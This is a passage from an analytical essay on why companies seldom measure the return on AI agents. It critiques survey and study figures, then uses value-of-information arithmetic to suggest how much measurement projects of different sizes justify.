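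The paper also wrongly reports a 43% reduction in the time for a test cycle, which by its own numbers fell 32.5%, from 8.0 hours to 5.4.

The savings are uncertain, partly because they come from surveys of how staff spent their time rather than from the company's accounts. They also include revenue that arrived earlier because new versions came out sooner. If a customer pays $100,000 three months early, the company gains about $2,500 in interest at 10% a year, not $100,000. The paper does not give separate amounts for the three kinds of saving, so readers cannot correct for this.

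The study has no comparison group, and Pasupuleti and colleagues acknowledge that the engineers may have become better at testing over the 18 months anyway. They do report results for Zephyr Enterprise, a conventional commercial product that chooses tests by fixed rules. Testing missed 8.3% of faults with the manual method, 5.3% with Zephyr and 2.1% with AINTMA.

Zephyr thus achieved nearly half of the improvement. For a company that already had Zephyr, or could buy it cheaply, AINTMA's benefit from catching faults would be only about half as large as its benefit over manual work. The language model's contribution may be smaller still. When the researchers removed its suggestions for new tests, the system's score for finding faults early fell only from 88.4% to 86.9%. The score fell to 75.2% when they used a simple rule in place of the part that learns which tests to run first. That part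 uses an older kind of machine learning that needs no language model.

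## How many practitioners measure the return, and why few do

The AINTMA study had faults, but it measured the old way of testing and a conventional product as well as the new system. Most teams that build AI agents seem to make neither comparison. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 39% of respondents had compared their agent with other software or with people doing the work. That figure comes from only about 31 people, so it matters who they were and what the researchers asked them.

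### Who answered the survey

Pan and colleagues ran the survey from late July to late October 2025. They advertised it at three events, two of them about AI agents, and on LinkedIn, Discord and X. Of the 306 people who gave valid responses, 294 had helped build an agent. The main results cover the 86 who said their agent was in production or a pilot. The researchers also held 30- to 90-minute interviews with 20 teams whose agents had real users.

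All 47 questions were optional, and some appeared only after a particular answer, so far fewer than 86 people answered most of them:

| Question | Number who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which gains is the agent meant to bring? | 66 | 80% chose productivity |
| Have you compared it with a solution that is not an agent? | About 31 | 39% yes; 35% not formally; 26% said no alternative exists |
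| Would you choose the agent over the alternatives? | Not stated | 83% yes |
| How do you check the quality of its output? | 31 | 74% use people; 52% use another model |

(Another version of the paper gives 73% for productivity, also out of 66. The number for the comparison question is an inference. The three shares match 12, 11 and 8 people out of 31, and 31 people answered the question about checking quality.)

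Even if the 31 respondents were a random sample, the true share that had made a comparison could be anywhere from about 24% to 56%. They were not a random sample, because the comparison question was in an optional second part of the questionnaire. People willing to answer more questions about their agent may also evaluate it more carefully, so the share among all builders could be lower.

Eight of the 31 said there was nothing to compare with. Of the other 23, about half (12) had made a comparison. Some of the eight may have defined the alternatives too narrowly, because a firm can always compare a new agent with not doing the work.

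Builders whose agents were not yet in use compared them with alternatives even less often. In the full data, which include prototypes and research projects, 16 of 47 people (34%) had made a comparison, but only four of the 16 people outside the main group had. These numbers are tiny. A comparison is most useful at the prototype stage, because the firm can still choose a script instead of an agent.

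The researchers asked about "target gains", so the 80% who named productivity had not necessarily measured it. A builder could say the goal was to complete tasks faster than the previous human or automated system without having timed that system.

### Time without cost

Teams that do measure the benefit of an agent mostly measure time. Pan and colleagues think productivity is such a popular aim partly because hours are easy to count, while a reduction in risk takes longer to verify. Only 12% of respondents said they wanted to reduce risk. To calculate a return from the time saved, a firm also needs to know what the hours are worth and what the agent costs, and the paper has no figures for either.

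The questionnaire did include a question about ROI for people whose agents were in production. They could choose from five bands, from "poor" (below 60%) to "exceptionally high" (above 150%), with 90% to 124% as "acceptable". The paper does not report the answers, which would have been hard to interpret. By the usual formula, a project that only recovers its cost has an ROI of 0%, and an agent that returns 1.5 times its cost has an ROI of 50%, which falls in the "poor" band. The bands make more sense if 100% means breaking even.

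The interviewers' list of 11 topics also covered the return. The sixth topic included how the agent's benefits, costs and ROI compared with those of the alternatives, and the ninth was how its total cost compared with its value. The interviewers gave priority to the first five topics and covered the last three, including the ninth, only if time allowed.

### The 83% who prefer the agent

Pan and colleagues report that 83% of the builders who had evaluated alternatives would choose the agent. This is weaker evidence for agents than it seems, because the figure covers only agents that somebody decided to use. A team that compared an agent with a script and found the script better would probably have used the script, and so would not appear in the results.

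Suppose 100 teams make this comparison and the agent is better in 50 cases. Of those 50 teams, 45 put the agent into use. Nine of the other 50 also do, because their managers want an agent. Of the 54 teams now using an agent, 45 (83%) prefer it, although it was better in only half of the comparisons.

Respondents were asked what they would choose if it were entirely up to them. Most were also engineers describing a system they had helped build, and accountants might have answered differently.

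The 83% is rounded from 82.6%, a share that is impossible with 12 people. The smallest group that gives it is 23, with 19 saying yes. Twenty-three is also the combined number of people who had compared their agent with an alternative and people who had not done so formally. The 83% may therefore include people who never made a formal comparison, although the questionnaire was designed to show the question only to those who had. Either way, the figure is weak evidence that agents beat the alternatives.

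### Other counts of who measures

Some surveys of managers give much higher figures. *Accountable Acceleration* (2025), by Wharton Human-AI Research and GBK Collective, surveyed 801 decision-makers at companies with revenue of at least $50 million. According to the press release, 72% of leaders track ROI metrics, but the examples it gives of such metrics are productivity and throughput. The 72% could therefore include managers who count how many reports their team writes but don't know what the AI costs.

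Cynozure's *AI adoption surges, but only 15% of organisations can prove financial impact* is at the other extreme. Cynozure, a British consultancy that sells help with measuring returns, surveyed 60 senior data and AI leaders in October and November 2025. Only 15% expressed the financial impact of data and AI in pounds or dollars, and 30% did not measure its value consistently. That 15% is nine people, so even with a random sample the true share could be between 8% and 26%.

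*The six-stage journey* (Srinivasan, 2026) describes a larger survey of 1,006 top executives in 11 countries. Srinivasan heads the Return on AI Institute, which sorts organisations into six stages, from pilots that nobody measures (stage 0) to formal reports to boards and investors (stage 5). The survey found 62% of organisations at stage 3 or below, where they cannot express the total value of their AI as one number. This includes the 30% at stage 3, which do measure results after launch. These figures imply that about 68% of organisations measure something after launch, but only 38% can express the total value as one number.

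That largely explains the gap between the surveys. The 68% is close to Wharton's 72%, and the share falls as the definition gets stricter:

| Source | Sample | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wharton Human-AI Research and GBK Collective | 801 decision-makers | Tracking ROI metrics, including productivity | 72% |
| Srinivasan | 1,006 executives | Measuring results after launch | 68% |
| Pan and colleagues | About 31 builders | Comparing the agent with other software or people | 39% |
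| Srinivasan | 1,006 executives | Giving the total value as one number | 38% |
| Google Cloud | 2,403 respondents | Judging success mainly by direct financial outcomes | 21% |
| Cynozure | 60 data leaders | Putting a money figure on the impact | 15% |

Unlike respondents in the other surveys, those in the Google Cloud survey could choose only one main measure. The most common choice, at 36%, was operational performance. A company that mainly tracks processing times may also calculate its savings.

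Only one row in the table covers comparison with an alternative. That row would include builders who compared their agent only with current staff, so the share of firms that know whether their agent is better than a script, or than dropping the step, is probably well below 39%.

### Missing baselines and bespoke work

Companies often don't record how the old process performed before an agent replaces it. Revenue Experts (2026), a newsletter, cites a survey by the start-up investor Plug and Play in which half of the companies with AI in production could not consistently measure whether it had returned any value. The newsletter argues that many discovered the problem only after the launch, when it was too late to record a baseline. ERP Today's *Companies Are Acting on AI Value They Haven’t Realized Yet* reports that many companies go from pilot to full use without a consistent way to track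 results.

Without a baseline, a firm will find it hard to calculate what it has saved. It can still compare the agent with a script by running both on last month's invoices. Timing a sample of cases before launch would provide a baseline and takes only a few hours, so the lack of a baseline does not explain why so few firms do this.

One possible reason is that the work is customized for each client. Pan and colleagues interviewed a team that builds voice agents, whose core features were easy to test. But most of the engineering went into adapting the agent to each client's products, tools and local way of speaking, and the team considered it impractical to build a standard test for every client.

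Quality is hard to compare when work is bespoke, but cost is only a little harder to compare than it is for standard work. The developers of the HR agent could still measure how long a task took from start to finish, which is most of the information needed to estimate the return roughly. Organizations also neglect to measure standard work, such as copying data from one form to another. The US housing department had no process for measuring what its RPA bots saved, although RPA is meant for standard, repetitive tasks.

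### Engineers, finance and sponsors

The people who build an agent rarely have all the figures they need to measure its return. Engineers know how often it fails and how many tokens it uses, while the finance department knows what the clerks cost and whether anyone's budget has fallen. Srinivasan reports that only 2% of organisations involve the chief financial officer in achieving and certifying the value of AI. In Cynozure's survey, 40% of organisations split responsibility for AI strategy among several executives and 17% had no clear owner for it. Even the finance department may lack some of the figures, because many companies cannot see all their AI running costs.

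I think this is one of the better explanations, because it accounts for teams that measure time carefully but never convert that time into money. It also suggests that a survey of engineers could miss comparisons made elsewhere in the company. But it can't be the main obstacle for a small project, because an engineer can ask what a clerk costs per hour, and a guess of $40 would usually be close enough.

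Srinivasan presents measurement as a way to get more value from AI. Where the finance chief is involved, 76% of organisations report high value, compared with 53% where the technology chief alone is responsible. However, the first group is only about 20 organisations (2% of 1,006), so the 76% is roughly 15 of them. The share reporting high value rises from 4% at stage 0 to 44% at stage 3 and 85% at stage 5. Measuring may help firms stop bad projects, but firms with good results are also more willing to report them to investors, and a firm with only a few pilots can hardly have gained much yet.

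Managers who persuaded their company to buy an agent may prefer not to know its return, because a good result would only confirm what everyone has been told and a bad one would embarrass them. The housing department relied on savings estimates from the offices that wanted the bots, until an outside inspector checked the estimates.

Direct evidence for this motive is scarce, since few managers would admit to it in a survey. Some organisations also publish unflattering results, as Alibaba did when customers gave its agent poor ratings. But if managers tend to measure when they expect good results, the returns they report will be higher than the average for all organisations. Wharton's *GenAI in the Enterprise* reports that three in four leaders have a positive ROI "among organizations that measure", but the study's press release applies the figure to enterprises in general. If 72% measure,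 three-quarters of them are only 54% of the total, and the returns of the 28% that don't measure are unknown.

### Fear of falling behind, and AI as a general tool

Some companies adopt AI without really deciding whether they should, so measuring the return would not inform any decision. *There Is a Number That Should Concern Every Leader* cites a May 2026 survey of 625 leaders by the consultancy BCG, in which 61% of chief executives said their boards were rushing the move to AI. The newsletter adds that most organisations choose a tool first and work out how to measure it later, often to justify the choice. Uber ranked its engineers by how much they used AI tools, which makes sense only if you assume that more use is better.

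By the middle of 2026 this explanation was somewhat weaker. About half of the leaders in KPMG's survey had delayed or scaled back an agent because of its expected cost, so adoption was no longer automatic. Fear of falling behind also applies mostly to AI in general, and is not a reason to prefer an agent to a script for a particular process. A cautious board might be just as pleased with a script that a coding agent wrote.

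Other companies buy AI as they buy e-mail, for all employees to use in many kinds of work. In a survey by Wharton Human-AI Research and GBK Collective, 73% of decision-makers said their organisations used generative AI for data analysis, 70% for summarising documents or meetings, and 64% for writing e-mails. The benefits are spread over hundreds of small tasks, which makes the return hard to measure.

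Not measuring the return is reasonable for a cheap assistant. A seat at $30 a month pays for itself if it saves an employee 45 minutes of useful time, or about two minutes a working day. Having each employee spend an hour recording their time would cost more than the month's fee. The firm can instead check who uses the assistant and cancel the other seats.

The comparison with e-mail fails when the bill depends on use. When an employee reaches Uber's limit of $1,500 a month for one coding tool, the company pays 50 times the price of the seat. The comparison fails even more clearly for an agent built to do one job, such as paying invoices, because that job has its own cost and result.

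### Slow benefits and fast-changing systems

Benefits can take years to appear. Even among the most successful projects in Deloitte's survey, only 13% had a return within 12 months. By the time the benefits appear, the firm may have reorganised, and the person who forecast them may have left.

This is a good reason not to calculate a final ROI after three months. But costs and most of the time savings that builders say they want start on the first day, so the firm can check interim targets long before it knows the final return.

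The system may also change before a study ends, since a firm that tests one model in spring may be using another by autumn. Repeating the test can also be difficult. Three of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had tried to add their agents to the automated tests they used for ordinary software, but struggled because the same input could produce different outputs.

Because AI models change quickly, short tests are more attractive than long, precise trials. A firm that has recorded the cost of its old process and kept past cases with correct answers can test a new model in days, since the cost record and most of the cases remain valid. It may also need to repeat an old comparison with a script, because coding agents have made scripts cheaper.

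### When it makes sense not to measure

A measurement is worth paying for only if it could change what the firm does. Suppose a small agent has a 70% chance of gaining the firm $30,000 over its life and a 30% chance of losing $20,000. If the firm builds it without any test, the expected gain is:

0.70 × $30,000 − 0.30 × $20,000 = $15,000

Now suppose a perfect test would reveal in advance whether the agent will succeed. The firm would build it only in the good case and otherwise do nothing:

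0.70 × $30,000 + 0.30 × $0 = $21,000

Economists call this $6,000 difference the value of perfect information. It is the most any test of this agent could be worth, and a randomised trial could easily cost more.

Real tests are worth less because they make mistakes. Imagine a pilot that catches 80% of bad agents but also rejects 10% of good ones. If the firm follows its result, the expected gain is:

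0.70 × 0.90 × $30,000 − 0.30 × 0.20 × $20,000 = $17,700

That is $2,700 better than building without a test, so the firm should spend no more than $2,700 on the pilot, including the cost of any delay. A less accurate pilot, which catches only 60% of bad agents and rejects 20% of good ones, is worth nothing, because the agent's expected gain would still be slightly above zero after a bad result and the firm would build it anyway.

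A measurement is also worth less once the firm has paid to set up the agent. Suppose setup accounts for $12,000 of the possible $20,000 loss. After that money is spent, even a perfect measurement can save the firm only the remaining $8,000. There is a 30% chance that the firm will need to avoid that loss, so the measurement is worth at most $2,400. This is one reason reviews after a launch seem pointless to the people who would have to do them.

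A test is worth most when the decision is close. With these gains and losses, the agent breaks even on average at a 40% chance of success, and perfect information is then worth $12,000. At a 95% chance, that information is worth $1,000. Some teams told Pan and colleagues that running an agent cost almost nothing compared with the doctors and engineers it helped. If the agent really did save those experts' time, these teams may have been right not to measure precisely.

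But these calculations compare the agent only with doing nothing. Suppose a script would reliably gain the firm $20,000. The agent's expected gain is $15,000, so a firm that never considered the script forgoes $5,000 on average. It could have learned this by asking a programmer for a quote. For a small project, finding the right alternative to compare with the agent can be worth more than any test of the agent, and it costs much less.

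### Hundreds of small decisions

Skipping the pilot may be sensible for one agent but wasteful for a company with hundreds, like the one whose audit found more than 400. If each of 400 agents had the odds in the example, the pilot would be worth 400 × $2,700, or $1.08 million.

The company could also share the cost of measuring across teams. Suppose a pilot costs $5,000 when each team organises its own. That is more than the pilot is worth, so every team rightly decides against it. If the company instead spends $200,000 on a shared system that records costs, sample checks and results, and each pilot then costs $500, it can run 400 pilots for a total of $400,000, including the system. The company gains $680,000.

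The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed already collect some of the data needed to calculate a return. Five of the 20 had built their own sets of test cases in nearly the same way, although they worked in fields as different as human resources and cloud computing. They started with questions and correct answers, collected feedback from users, and had experts check and extend the set. Teams that use a second model to judge live output also have people check a fixed share of cases, such as 5%, even when the second model's confidence is high. Those checks give an error rate. A company that also recorded the model cost of each case and the minutes people spend on it would have most of what it needs to calculate a return.

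A shared system also lets the company learn how accurate its forecasts are. If teams predict an average saving of $30,000 and finished projects save an average of $18,000, the next team can lower its estimate by 40% before any testing.

The $680,000 figure is optimistic because it assumes that all 400 decisions are still open and that managers would drop an agent after a bad result. The decisions are not still open if the agents are already running, and measuring only adds to costs if managers ignore the results.

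### Earlier IT projects

Firms were poor at reviewing their IT investments long before they had language models. Kumar (1990), in *Post Implementation Evaluation of Computer-Based Information Systems*, surveyed managers about what happened after a new system went live. The people who had designed a system did much of the evaluation. They looked mainly at whether its output was accurate and timely, and less often at its effects on the organisation. The review seemed intended mainly to close the project rather than to improve the system.

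Much of this also applies to AI agents. Their builders also check mainly whether the output is correct, and the builders are often the ones who judge whether the agent was worth having. Comparing the rates directly would be misleading, because reviewing a system after launch is different from comparing it with an alternative. But the older research makes it unlikely that AI's novelty is the main reason so few firms measure its return.

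Three decades later, audits of RPA bots in the US government still found savings claimed without evidence. Those bots followed fixed rules and did standard work, so bespoke tasks and changing models cannot explain the missing evidence. Missing baselines, divided responsibility and sponsors with nothing to gain from a review are old problems, and they probably explain more of the lack of measurement than anything specific to AI does.

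AI differs from conventional software in ways that make measurement more useful. An agent's running cost is harder to predict, and a good result at launch may not last if the model changes. AI projects also seem to fail more often. Provost and Ipeirotis cite a study by the research organisation RAND which found that more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate of other IT projects. In the example above, doubling the chance of failure from 30% to 60% would raise the value of perfect information from $6,000 to $12,000.

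### How much to measure

The same odds give very different budgets for projects of different sizes. The last column uses the pilot that catches 80% of bad agents:

| Project | Possible result | Value of perfect information | Value of the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Gain $3,000 or lose $2,000 | $600 | $270 |
| Medium | Gain $30,000 or lose $20,000 | $6,000 | $2,700 |
| Large | Gain $3 million or lose $2 million | $600,000 | $270,000 |

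For a small project, the firm can spend about half a day on the evaluation. Timing 20 invoices takes two and a half hours, or $100 at $40 an hour. Another hour is enough to ask whether anyone needs the step and whether a script or an existing program could do it. After three months, somebody should look at the bill and check that people still use the agent.

Provost and Ipeirotis's rating scheme can be used to choose quickly between several such ideas without calculating an ROI. Ratings run from low to very high. The rating for likelihood of success depends on whether people would use the product, whether the firm can build it, whether it has the right data, and whether the AI can be accurate enough. A low rating on any of these limits the overall likelihood of success. For example, if nobody can find the current policy on parental leave, an agent that answers questions about it is unlikely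 to succeed, however good the model is.

A medium-sized project justifies spending about $2,000 on measuring its return. Half pays a clerk to mark 100 past cases with the correct results. The rest pays for running the agent and a rough version of the best non-AI alternative on those cases. It also covers recording how often people have to check or take over the agent's work in the first month. The finance department should agree beforehand on what an hour saved is worth and which budget will fall. The team should also write down what result would make it stop the project.

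For a large project, such as an agent for 50 offices, a randomised trial costs little compared with what the project could lose. The trial should include some offices that use the script instead of the agent, and someone who did not sponsor the project should analyse the results. Random checks after the rollout would show whether the saving lasts.

A project with a small budget can still put a lot of money at risk. An agent that costs $2,000 but can change suppliers' bank details could lose the firm $200,000, so its permissions and errors need as much attention as those of a large project. Small agents can also grow, so a firm could set a limit of, say, $500 a month, above which an agent needs a proper comparison with the alternatives before anyone extends it.
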